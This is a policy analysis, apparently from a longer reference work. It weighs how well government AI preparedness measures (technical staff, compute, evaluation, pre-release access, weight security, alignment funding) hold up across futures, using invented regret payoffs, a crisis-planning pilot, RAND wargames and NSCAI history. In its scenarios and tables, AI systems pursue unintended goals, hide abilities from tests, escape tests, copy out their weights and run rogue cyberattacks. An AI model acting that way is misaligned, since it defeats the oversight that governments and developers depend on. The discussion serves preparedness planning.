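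A measure's regret in a given future is the highest payoff that any available choice would bring in that future, minus the measure's own payoff. A planner using the minimax regret rule from decision theory finds each measure's largest regret across all the futures, then chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a government can set up an evaluation office, launch a crash project to build AGI, or do nothing. It considers three possible futures: AI progresses slowly, rival states compete for the lead, or AI systems pursue goals their developers never intended. The payoffs below are invented and measured relative to doing nothing, which always scores zero.

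| Choice | Slow progress | Rivalry | Misaligned systems | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation office | −1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Crash AGI project | −6 | 9 | −10 | 15 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

In the rivalry, the crash project is the best choice, with a payoff of 9. The office has a payoff of 4, so its regret is 5, and the regret of inaction is 9. If systems are misaligned, the office is best, with a payoff of 5. The crash project has a payoff of −10, so its regret is 15. If progress is slow, doing nothing is best, and the office has a regret of 1 and the crash project a regret of 6.

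The office ranks first because its largest regret is only 5. It isn't strictly a no-regret measure, since it leaves the government slightly worse off than inaction would if progress is slow. It also falls well short of the crash project in the rivalry. But it never does very badly, which is roughly what authors mean by "robust".

In a fourth future, officials abuse the access to AI that these programmes give them, for example by using unreleased models to spy on political opponents. The office scores −10, the crash project −12 and inaction 0. Adding this future doubles the office's largest regret to 10, while the crash project's stays at 15 and inaction's at 9. Inaction now wins, although the scores in the first three futures haven't changed.

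An author can therefore make a measure look robust, without being dishonest, by leaving out the future where it does the most harm. People seldom think of futures in which they are the problem. The five dangers that Mitre described to the Senate, for instance, do not include abuse of AI by the American government. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends exposing a proposal's optimistic assumptions with "what if" questions, such as "What if the CEO secretly wants to be a dictator?" A government that plans to hold powerful models should ask the same about its own officials.

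The extra future can also lead to a better design. Suppose legislators give the office narrow powers and outside inspectors. This lowers its payoff by one point in each of the first three futures but raises its payoff under abuse from −10 to −3. Its payoffs are now −2, 3, 4 and −3, and its largest regret is 6, from the rivalry, so the office again beats inaction.

Minimax regret has weaknesses too. It doesn't account for how likely each future is. If the first three futures are equally likely, the original office has a better average payoff than inaction as long as the chance of abuse is below about 21 per cent. Someone who trusts the country's courts and press might therefore keep the office as it is. Small changes to numbers that nobody can measure can also change the result. If abuse subtracted 8 points instead of 10, the original office would have the lowest maximum regret.

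The result also depends on which choices are compared. If the government rules out a crash project, the largest regret from inaction falls from 9 to 5, because the nine points that the project might have gained are no longer available. A think tank that compares its proposal only with reckless alternatives will get a result that favors the proposal. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions the recommendation depends on.

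### A pilot with many scenarios

A pilot from August 2026 comes closer than any of the reports to testing government preparations systematically. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated the capabilities a government would need in a wide range of AI crises. They wanted an alternative to ranking risks by likelihood, because even a correct ranking can mislead. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but when a pandemic came, the preparations had not allowed for a virus that people spread before they had symptoms.

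#### Choosing the scenarios

Planners can also go wrong by collecting scenarios as they occur to them. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities favoured counterterrorism at the expense of preparing for other threats.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing the dimensions of their scenario library before adding any scenarios. They covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three questions with two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They then looked for a scenario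 to fit each combination and, where several fitted, preferred the most severe.

A full library would have 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues count 28 in one place and 29 in another. The method lets readers see what the team chose to vary, though it doesn't remove bias, since another team would have asked different questions. It also makes sure the library includes accidents as well as attacks, and abuse by people with legitimate authority as well as by criminals.

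#### Rating the capabilities

The team defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. It listed 65. For each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- Does the crisis create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

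The rater then writes down reasons before scoring the capability's effectiveness and side effects, each on a three-point scale. Because the ratings stay separate, a government can apply different decision rules to the same table, and the pilot tried five such rules.

| Rule | When a capability counts as useful in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, is at least partly effective and has less than severe side effects |
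| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and has less than severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no realistic substitute |
| Worst case | It meets the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human survival |

The name "no-regret" overstates what the first rule measures, which is how widely a capability would help rather than whether a government would be better off without it. A capability can do significant harm to bystanders and still qualify, as long as the harm isn't severe. If a scenario creates no need for a capability, the capability's score drops a little, but the rule doesn't deduct the cost of building it.

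#### What the pilot found

Two kinds of coordination, institutional mobilisation and international joint action, scored highest under nearly every rule. If that result held up, governments could start organising before they agreed on how much risk to accept. But when only decisive effects counted, institutional mobilisation fell to 0.04, or about one of the 28 scenarios. Containing a deployed model scored highest under that rule, rising to 0.32, or about nine scenarios.

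Like coordination, technical staff and evaluation capacity help in most crises but probably can't stop an attack. A government that adopted only the widely useful measures could understand a crisis very well and still be unable to end it.

Governments would also struggle to improvise. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could put together in time was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), because existing institutions could meet some of the need. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. Buying half of them would provide less than half the protection, so each purchase is harder to justify on its own.

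These numbers are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. For actions that no government has tried, the ratings are informed guesses. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, and they don't show when to start funding a capability.

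The library also has a gap, because every scenario in it is a crisis. The team compared the scenarios with the British government's five worlds for 2030 and found that each fitted at least two. It concluded that preparing for the scenarios was no-regret under the government's own view of the future. But only about 14 per cent of the scenarios fitted Slow Burn, the world with the slowest progress. In that world most of the new capabilities would go unused, and the no-regret rating leaves out their cost.

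The practical advice holds up despite this objection because following it would cost little if AI stalled. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and to check which laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators would help in an emergency.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

In its crisis games, RAND instead gives officials and analysts one crisis at a time and records what they ask for. A game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, 12 to 18 months in the future, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear about a crisis and discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Some groups finish by identifying what the government should have done earlier.

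Note-takers record the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they wished someone had written. After RAND published the first report on the games in October 2025, its researcher Rich Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios over the previous year. The three reports compared here cover 20 runs. The newest, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten exercises with 119 participants.

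| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | What players wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have built AGI | 6 | Ways to check claims about AI, and a framework for working with companies |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack that turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents | 4 | Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a response plan |
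| Viral Uplift | A pandemic from an AI-generated virus, and a race to acquire similar weapons | 10 | Biological surveillance and early warning |

#### Did the requests change with the crisis?

Predd and colleagues report that players in the Two Moonshots scenario often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules for American laboratories. They also discussed giving the laboratories government data, some of it classified. These measures would have helped little against the virus in the Viral Uplift scenario, where players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular people and states that might misuse them.

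Players in the same game also disagreed. In Two Moonshots, those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

All three groups wanted better ways to find out what was happening. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues found that the right response to a cyberattack depended almost entirely on who or what had launched it. Players wanted to mobilise if it was China, in case China also moved against Taiwan, but they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks if it was rogue AI. A government could hardly do both, so players put great value on learning the cause.

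Under the invented payoffs, a government that knew which of the first three futures it faced would have no regret in any of them. It could do nothing under slow progress, launch the crash project in the rivalry and set up the office if systems were misaligned. Information is valuable whenever the best choice differs between futures, which is a good reason for reports to keep recommending technical staff and evaluation. But the information has to arrive in time and someone has to act on it, and White House officials have sometimes ignored the testers they already have.

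The agreement is also narrower than it looks. An epidemiologist who tracks an unusual fever and an engineer who analyzes a rogue AI agent both provide early warning, but they need different training and equipment. Increasing CAISI's staff would meet only a small part of what the players in Viral Uplift asked for.

#### What players did not ask for

Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities and five plans that players wanted in Robot Insurgency. Neither list includes government compute, weight security or public funding for alignment research. Players did want to understand a rogue agent's motives, and alignment research funded years earlier might have helped with that. Many of their other requests fall outside the six measures. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, communications that a rogue agent could not compromise, and a back channel to Beijing. Some suggested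 building physical shutdown switches into robots.

This is only weak evidence against the missing measures. People who join a crisis after it has begun think about how to respond, and by then it is too late to protect weights or fund research. Players in such games will therefore tend to favour measures that work during an emergency over measures that prevent one.

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), another RAND study, also recommends more government expertise in AI and more access to it, along with stronger infrastructure and further wargames. It adds some support from a different set of questions, about cyberattacks, but it comes from the same institution.

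#### Changing the future halfway through

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a game that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with equal abilities and few safety constraints, and anyone could download its weights.

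The officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that did nothing about the copies of the competing model on criminals' own computers. A second turn like this tests a measure much harder than one in which the crisis only gets worse, because it removes something the measure relies on. Early access to FlowGPT would have helped in the first turn, but in the second a government would also have needed early access to the competing model. Even excellent protection of FlowGPT's weights would have kept little from the criminals, because they already had the other model.

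RAND has also considered giving players what earlier groups requested. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. If those players made no better decisions than the earlier ones, the requests would be a poor guide to spending. They also plan to compare results across scenarios to find capabilities that help in several of them. Until these reruns and comparisons are done, the reports show only what players believed would help.

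### Strategies that claim to suit many futures

Some authors say a whole strategy is robust without rating it in each scenario. The arguments for three such strategies differ: one is about limiting what a government can lose, another about surviving whatever happens, and the third about keeping options open.

#### IFP's 23 recommendations

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. The Institute for Progress examined the request and accepted that the danger was uncertain. As of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. IFP also allowed that even fully automated research might only keep progress going at its present rate. It therefore proposed measures that should be worth taking without a decision to slow anything down. Each had to meet five criteria:

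- It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger proves unlikely.
- It should not systematically put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse.

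These criteria cover more futures than most reports consider. The third deals with slow progress, and the last with abuse of power. But they mainly limit the harm a measure can do. They do not test how much it would help if the danger were real, so a harmless but useless measure could pass all five.

Some of the 23 recommendations meet the criteria better than others. More electricity would be useful for many purposes besides AI. Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment would cost American and allied companies sales, and if AI progress stalled, delaying China would bring little benefit. In a rivalry, the controls might give the United States more time, as IFP intends, or they might make China less willing to join the talks on AI risks that IFP also recommends. IFP argues that a longer lead gives the United States more leverage in such talks.

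The list also relies heavily on one agency. Seven of the 23 recommendations name CAISI, which would write guidelines, lead a consortium on verification technology, run prize competitions and help protect model weights. If Congress refused the $84 million budget, or the White House kept replacing CAISI's directors, several recommendations would become harder to carry out at once, even if each looked robust on its own.

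In their article for Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that they weren't certain the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides, so their preference for preparation over slowing down is reasonable. But the preparation overlaps with only some of the six measures. They make separate recommendations for evaluation capacity and weight security, and shared test machines provide some compute, but they make no separate recommendation for pre-release access or public funding for alignment research.

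#### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States should concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, rather than try to win a race to it or restrict progress towards it. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, to make an attack less tempting and a rival's sudden advance less frightening.

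A strategy of resilience would do well if leads in AI are short or hard to turn into military power. A country that could absorb shocks would then have little reason to start a war or take risks with unsafe systems. Resilience would also help against criminals and rogue agents. RAND argued similarly in July 2026 that a country able to manage AI incidents could gain an advantage over others as they become more common.

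Rideout suits many futures, but it could fail badly if the first state to reach AGI gained an overwhelming and enduring advantage. The United States would then have prepared to survive a contest that it needed to win. Rideout therefore has to take a position on whether the first state would gain such an advantage, a question that also divided players in Two Moonshots. Frelinger and Mueller treat the expectation of such an advantage as a cause of the dangerous race, and that expectation can do damage even if it is wrong.

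The strategy could also be expensive if AI progressed slowly. Backup systems would still be useful, but countermeasures to weapons nobody had built would be much harder to justify. Even defensive systems might alarm a rival who thought they would let the United States attack without fear of retaliation.

#### Radical optionality

Frelinger and Mueller want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options, and IFP wants to create options for international cooperation. "Radical optionality" is a more ambitious version of the same idea, in which governments invest heavily now in the ability to act later and postpone decisions about what to do. This approach would favour most of the six measures. Staff, evaluation and early access help officials see when they need to act, and securing model weights keeps a model from spreading before they can act.

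Keeping options open appeals to people with different views about AI, and it is especially valuable when a harm would be irreversible. For example, a government can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, but if it delays the release, it can still decide later.

However, an option is useful only if the government recognises when to use it and can still act then. Officials who always wait for better evidence may let every option expire. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues covers what governments should be able to do, but not when they should prepare to do it. A plan with options therefore needs triggers, such as those Sarma and colleagues proposed, and a named person with the authority to respond.

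It also matters who will hold the options. A government could use a power to shut down data centres against a rogue model, but a president could use the same power to silence a company. Its designers may trust the present government, but they can't choose its successors. In the invented example, a broader set of powers would improve the payoff if systems were misaligned and worsen it if officials abused their access. Judicial review and expiry dates deliberately remove some options, and a government that wants its powers to be robust should accept that loss.

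### Planning for the worst case

Some planners would skip the comparison and prepare for the most dangerous future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, want governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake that ended in human extinction, but a government can recover from creating an office it turns out not to need.

The invented payoffs measure each choice only against inaction. To represent this argument, they must also include how bad each future would be if the government did nothing. Suppose that, without government action, misaligned systems would make everyone 50 points worse off. Inaction would then score −50, the evaluation office −45 and the crash project −60. A planner who looks only at the worst possible outcome would choose the office, because its worst score is the least bad of the three.

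The 10 points lost to the abuse of access are far fewer than 45, so the abuse doesn't change this planner's choice. Inaction is still the best choice under the minimax regret rule, because subtracting 50 points from every choice doesn't change the differences between them. Two cautious planners can therefore use the same numbers and disagree if one compares how bad the outcomes are and the other compares how much the government could have improved them.

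The pilot offers some support for worst-case planning. Scenarios of global catastrophe required nine of the 13 rated capabilities. Scenarios that threatened human survival added only four, all of them ways to contain AI by cutting off computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure. If fuller ratings confirmed this, preparing for the very worst outcomes would require fairly few additional capabilities. But the library had only seven scenarios that severe, so the finding could easily change.

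Containment also shows where this reasoning can go wrong. The authority to cut off any model or data centre in the country would be dangerous if a faction inherited it. If a planner scores permanent dictatorship at −60 and thinks the new powers would make it possible, inaction has the least bad worst outcome. Because the answer depends on which catastrophes the planner considers, a planner who considers only one will be far too confident.

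Severe scenarios can also distort spending, as terrorism distorted American emergency planning. When several scenarios fitted, Mengesha and colleagues preferred the severe ones, so their results probably overstate the need for drastic measures. Worst-case planning seems most defensible when it adds a cheap precaution to measures that already help in milder futures, and it is a poor reason to build something expensive that only the worst future would need.

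### The six measures in four futures

The table tests the six measures against the four futures from the invented example. The entries are judgements made for this reference from the evidence in the earlier sections, not the results of a formal rating.

| Measure | Slow progress | Rivalry between states | Misaligned systems | State abuse of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Small benefit: agencies buy better systems | Large benefit: officials can check claims about AI | Large benefit, if officials listen | Harmful: a faction gains skilled help |
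| Government compute | Small loss for a test cluster, large loss for a giant data centre | Mixed: supports secret work but may alarm rivals | Benefit: testers have machines when commercial ones are offline | Harmful: outsiders can't see how officials use it |
| Evaluation capacity | Small loss: less to test | Large benefit: covers foreign models too | Large benefit, but models may hide abilities or escape from tests | Mixed: tests inform the public only if officials publish them |
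| Pre-release access | Little effect | Benefit for repairing defences, at the cost of some delay | Benefit, if testers have enough time | Very harmful if officials can use models in secret |
| Weight security | Benefit up to SL3, mostly wasted at SL5 | Large benefit while closed models keep a lead | Benefit: a model finds it harder to copy itself out | Mixed: stops thieves but also keeps out independent researchers |
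| Alignment funding | Small benefit: more reliable products | Benefit: armed forces can depend on their systems | Potentially the largest benefit, if results come in time | Harmful: obedient models replace people who might refuse orders |

No measure is strictly no-regret across all four futures. Most of the serious harm comes from abuse of access, and a government can reduce that harm by adding outside oversight rather than dropping the measures. Such oversight would cause some delay and loss of secrecy in a rivalry, but very little of either if progress were slow.

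## What defence reports recommended before AGI

The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), published in March 2021, included versions of four of the six measures. Congress had set up the 15-member commission to advise on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The report ran to 750 pages, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commission worried most about China, which it saw as the first challenger since the Second World War to threaten American technological dominance.

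AGI was a minor subject in the commission's plans for staff, testing and research. The most closely related item was "more general AI", one of 11 research areas the commission wanted the government to fund because companies might not invest much in them.

### The 2021 proposals and their prices

NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* calls the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to making the United States "AI-ready by 2025". One proposed remedy was a US Digital Service Academy, a university to train civilian technologists, modelled on the five military academies. Students would take a four-year degree, work as interns in agencies and technology companies, and go through the security clearance process before graduating. They would then owe the government five years' work, Federal News Network reported. When the commission first proposed the academy in July 2020, it asked for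 $40 million over two years for initial administrative costs. It expected the first class to graduate by 2027, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO leads federal tech college initiative*.

A second remedy was a civilian reserve corps, whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. That equals one weekend a month plus two weeks, the traditional commitment of an American military reservist. The 2020 version would have paid much of members' university tuition in return for part-time service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

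For computing power, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) proposes a modest $30 million a year to start the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), with additional contributions from companies. The money would pay for staff and cloud computing, which was chosen partly to avoid the start-up costs of a government-run data centre. The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which Congress had asked for a detailed plan, also designed the resource for researchers and students.

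The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) considered the usual ways of testing military equipment inadequate for AI. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* called for an entirely new type of testing, with new or updated test ranges at the Defense Department. The commission also wanted NIST to supply standards and performance measures and refresh them regularly. The National Academies (2023) quoted the same call in a study of how the military tests AI.

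The largest sums were for research. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, from about $1 billion to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The Defense Department would spend another $8 billion a year by 2025. A new National Technology Foundation, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year, would fund AI and seven other fields, such as biotechnology and quantum computing. The commission also proposed 30 more university-based AI institutes, costing $600 million in total.

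Congress provided far less than the commission recommended. In fiscal 2025 the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. The commission had recommended $16 billion for that year.

### Earlier calls for technical staff

The advice to hire technologists is older than NSCAI. The commission warned that agencies which rely entirely on contractors for digital expertise lose the ability to judge what they are buying, and it cited a 2015 article on the subject from a defence procurement magazine. The 2017 National Security Strategy promised rapid hiring, faster security clearances and competitive salaries for technical staff, in a passage that Lewik's *Understand Worldwide Science and Technology (S&T) Trends* reproduces. CNAS (2019) warned that only about 6 per cent of the professional federal workforce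 was under 30, compared with 24 per cent of the American workforce.

Reports in these years made much the same recommendation, to recruit technical staff, for different reasons. In 2017 the aim was to keep a scientific lead over other countries, in 2019 to renew an ageing workforce, and in 2021 to prepare the armed forces and intelligence agencies for AI. CNAS had been asking for technical recruits for at least six years before it published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, its 2025 report on AI risks.

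### Old and new wording compared

Two of the measures show how much can change under a similar name.

| Measure | In 2021 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of technical staff | Members "work at least 38 days each year as advisors, instructors, or developers" (NSCAI) | "non-governmental AI talent to provide support to Federal efforts", as needed (White House, 2026) |
| Evaluation | "assurances that they will perform as intended" (NSCAI, on AI systems) | "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing of frontier AI models" (White House, 2024) |

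In NSPM-11, the White House gave officials 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve". The concept is "untested", as Small Wars Journal (2026) said, but not entirely "novel", because the commission had proposed something like it six years earlier.

The two reserves would do different work, though. NSCAI wanted reservists to work part-time throughout the year, teaching officials about AI, sorting data and helping to plan projects. NSPM-11 doesn't specify how much reservists would work, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation interprets the reserve as extra capacity for a crisis. A crisis reserve suits the emergencies in RAND's games better than a teaching corps would. But a specialist who has never worked in government may spend the first days of an emergency learning whom to call, which they would already know if they had regularly worked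 there 38 days a year.

In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes completing the reservists' security clearances in advance. The group also wants Congress to establish the reserve by law, because an executive action provides no funding and may not survive a change of administration.

Recommendations on evaluation changed more. NSCAI was thinking mainly of AI that the government would use, such as software that identifies objects in images, and it worried that these systems would fail in unfamiliar conditions. The second quotation in the table comes from the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden issued in October 2024 and NSPM-11 later replaced. It assigned the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to test companies' models for dangerous abilities. A model that writes excellent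 malware could pass the kind of reliability test NSCAI wanted and still have a dangerous ability of concern to the institute.

The older kind of testing has continued alongside the newer one. NSPM-11 also directed officials to plan an AI test range and to standardise how national security agencies test AI. Both instructions closely resemble NSCAI's advice.

### Carried over, altered or new

A measure counts here as carried over if its main design stayed the same, as altered if its purpose or what it applies to changed, and as new if the older texts contain only a loosely similar measure.

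| Measure | Older version | Version in the AGI reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Faster hiring, better pay, an academy and a reserve | Faster hiring, better pay, secondments and a reserve | Carried over |
| Government compute | Shared cloud computing for researchers and students | Secure clusters for testing, military use and emergencies, besides academic computing | Altered |
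| Evaluation capacity | Tests of whether the government's own AI works | Tests of whether companies' models are dangerous | Altered |
| Pre-release access | Ordinary testing by a buyer | Testing of models that the government may never buy | New |
| Weight security | General defences against espionage and tampering | Protection of one very valuable file, up to SL5 | New |
| Alignment funding | Research on robust AI whose users can understand it | Research that also looks for hidden goals and ways to control AI | Altered |

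Going by their names, the measures in the table on talent, computing and testing are old, and those on weight security and pre-release access are newer, as one would expect. Only the measure on technical staff kept roughly the same content, though the job of those staff changed.

In 2021 the commission wanted officials who could write software and build AI themselves, and rejected the idea that government should manage projects and outsource all development. Under NSPM-11, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, and build their own only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. CFR describes the United States as a leading customer for a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Government engineers are still useful, but more of their work is now checking what companies have built.

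Alignment research is a less obvious example of a recommendation that changed. NSCAI asked for research on interpretability, so that users could tell whether a system was working as intended, and for better methods to predict and control what AI systems do, especially when several of them interact. A researcher looking for hidden goals could use much of that work. But NSCAI was concerned with brittle or vulnerable systems, which are a different problem from a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it.

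The commission's chapter on testing comes closest to addressing weight security in two footnotes, which warn that sensors and monitoring tools added to an AI system could themselves give spies a way in. By October 2024 the Biden White House was worried about "critical technical artifacts", meaning anything that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use. Model weights fit that description well. The White House relied partly on existing tools. For example, it told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to such artifacts.

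The same memorandum formally made the AI Safety Institute responsible for leading voluntary tests before release. It also left agencies free to run their own tests, including before release, to judge whether a system was suitable. Armies have long run this second kind of test on equipment before adopting it, but asking to examine a product because of what other people might do with it was new.

Each idea existed by the year given, but someone may have proposed it earlier in a less prominent document. RAND's report on weight security also dates from 2024.

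### How solutions can come before problems

Organisation theorists have long argued that people often have a solution before they have a problem. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied "organised anarchies", which are organisations with inconsistent goals, methods their own members don't fully understand, and participants who come and go. Universities were their main example. The description also fits American AI policy quite well, since nobody knows how to control AGI and CAISI lost two directors in 2026.

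Cohen and colleagues argued that decisions in such places come from four fairly independent streams: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice, such as a budget meeting. People bring whatever problems and favourite solutions they have at the time, as if throwing them into a garbage can, and the decision depends heavily on what is in the can that day. They described a solution as "an answer actively looking for a question". A firm that sells computers, for example, looks for payroll problems that its customers haven't yet noticed.

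Levine's *In Defense of Institutions as "Garbage Cans"* describes a hypothetical professor who consistently argues for creating a new post. The professor could present it as the answer to falling enrolment one year and to a new branch of science the next.

The paper also contains a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and 20 problems. In each period, every decision-maker and every problem moves to the available choice closest to completion. The organisation makes a choice once the decision-makers have put in enough effort to deal with all the problems attached to it. A choice with no problems attached therefore needs no effort, and the organisation can make it without solving anything.

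But the simulation only weakly supports the claim that solutions look for problems. It represents solutions as a single number, 0.6, which scales down everyone's effort, so it never matches a particular solution to a particular problem. The claim rests on the theorists' observations of organisations, mostly universities.

The political scientist John Kingdon adapted the model to government in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. The streams usually run separately, but a crisis or a new administration sometimes opens a "policy window", when an advocate with a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. Windows close quickly, so proposals written in advance have a large advantage. NSCAI prepared for this unusually well by supplying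 draft laws and executive orders along with its advice, as it explains in presenting the report.

#### What the two theories predict

If the garbage can model describes the AGI reports, the same measures should have been proposed for one problem after another, largely unchanged. Advice on technical staff fits the model well, because it stayed much the same while the stated reason for it changed from foreign competition to an ageing workforce and then to AI. The other measures fit less well, since most of them changed along with the problem.

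According to Kingdon, an old proposal is not taken up until an event makes it attractive. The reserve fits this pattern, since the White House took it up in June 2026, two months after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos had alarmed officials. Kingdon also says that advocates reshape their proposals to suit the moment, so only a change in the design itself suggests that anyone reconsidered the measure.

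Government compute passes this stricter test. NSCAI wanted to avoid a government-run data centre, whereas IFP asked the Defense Department to build and operate a secure one. Different people wrote the two proposals, so the contrast does not show one institution changing its position, but it does show that IFP was not simply copying the earlier list. Pre-release access and weight security are even stronger evidence, because neither theory gives much reason to expect new measures from an old stock of solutions.

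### Repeating advice that nobody followed

Reports may repeat old advice on staff because the shortage never ended, though habit may also play a part. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviews have repeatedly found that the American military has too few people with AI skills. The Defense Department can't reliably identify which of its staff have those skills or which posts need them.

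The causes of the shortage have lasted too. *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, from rebuilding.tech, reports that personnel specialists with no background in the subject assess the applicants for 90 per cent of open federal posts. Applicants rate their own abilities, and those who claim expertise in everything advance. A system like this would keep producing the same shortage whatever the current danger, and honest analysts would keep recommending reform.

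Explanations for why technologists avoid government work have changed, however. In 2021 NSCAI said they stayed away mainly because they expected little meaningful work and outdated tools, and that pay was a lesser obstacle. CNAS and Americans for Responsible Innovation now put much more weight on salaries. The simpler explanation for this change is that pay at AI companies has risen enormously since 2021, though advocates could instead be keeping a remedy and finding new reasons for it. Britain's success in recruiting researchers by offering computing power and early access to models suggests that NSCAI's point about tools also still applies.

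An old measure can also suit a new danger with little redesign. An engineer who can test whether a military image classifier fails in fog already knows how to design a fair test, keep the answers secret and interpret a small sample. That engineer would have to learn a lot about language models, but less than a beginner would. But another report that repeats old advice adds little evidence for that advice unless it explains why earlier attempts failed.

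### Proposals that dropped out

Several prominent proposals from 2021 seem to be missing from the six AGI texts compared earlier. If authors had merely added AGI to an old list of recommendations, most of that list should have survived.

Even on the commission's schedule, the academy's first graduates would not have arrived until 2027, and they would have started in junior posts. Federal agencies would also have had to find suitable work for them. GAO, Congress's audit office, raised this difficulty with a roundtable of federal technology leaders in October 2021. For anyone who thinks AGI could arrive by 2030, an academy that takes years to train entry-level staff is a poor investment. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes scholarships for graduate study in return for government service, which would produce more specialised staff sooner.

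Proposals can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AGI. Kingdon argued that ideas survive among specialists if they are practical, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. On that account, the National Technology Foundation, at $20 billion a year, would have faded regardless of views on AGI. The academy's start-up request was only $40 million, not much more than the research resource cost for a year, and the research resource survived. But running a university would eventually have cost far more, so cost may also partly explain why the academy disappeared.

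The Open Knowledge Network, a cheaper proposal, also disappeared from later reports. It would have been a public store of facts about the world, costing $25 million a year, on which researchers and companies could build AI systems. Language models have since learned a great deal from ordinary text, which makes such a store less useful, so the proposal seems to have been dropped more because the technology changed than because money was tight.

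The commission recommended funding research towards more general AI because companies might neglect it. Companies have since made it one of the most expensive projects in the world. The six texts are mostly about how a government should prepare for general AI that somebody else builds.

Autonomous weapons and privacy each had a chapter in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), but neither is among the six measures. Their absence is weak evidence that anyone judged them unimportant, because NSPM-11 deals with both. For example, it orders an update of the Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

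In 2024 SCSP, the think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, asked for $32 billion for AI research, the same amount that the commission had named three years earlier. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and private investment in AI had grown to more than $109 billion a year. A fresh estimate would probably have produced a different number, so SCSP probably reused the commission's figure.

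## Shared funders, staff and authors

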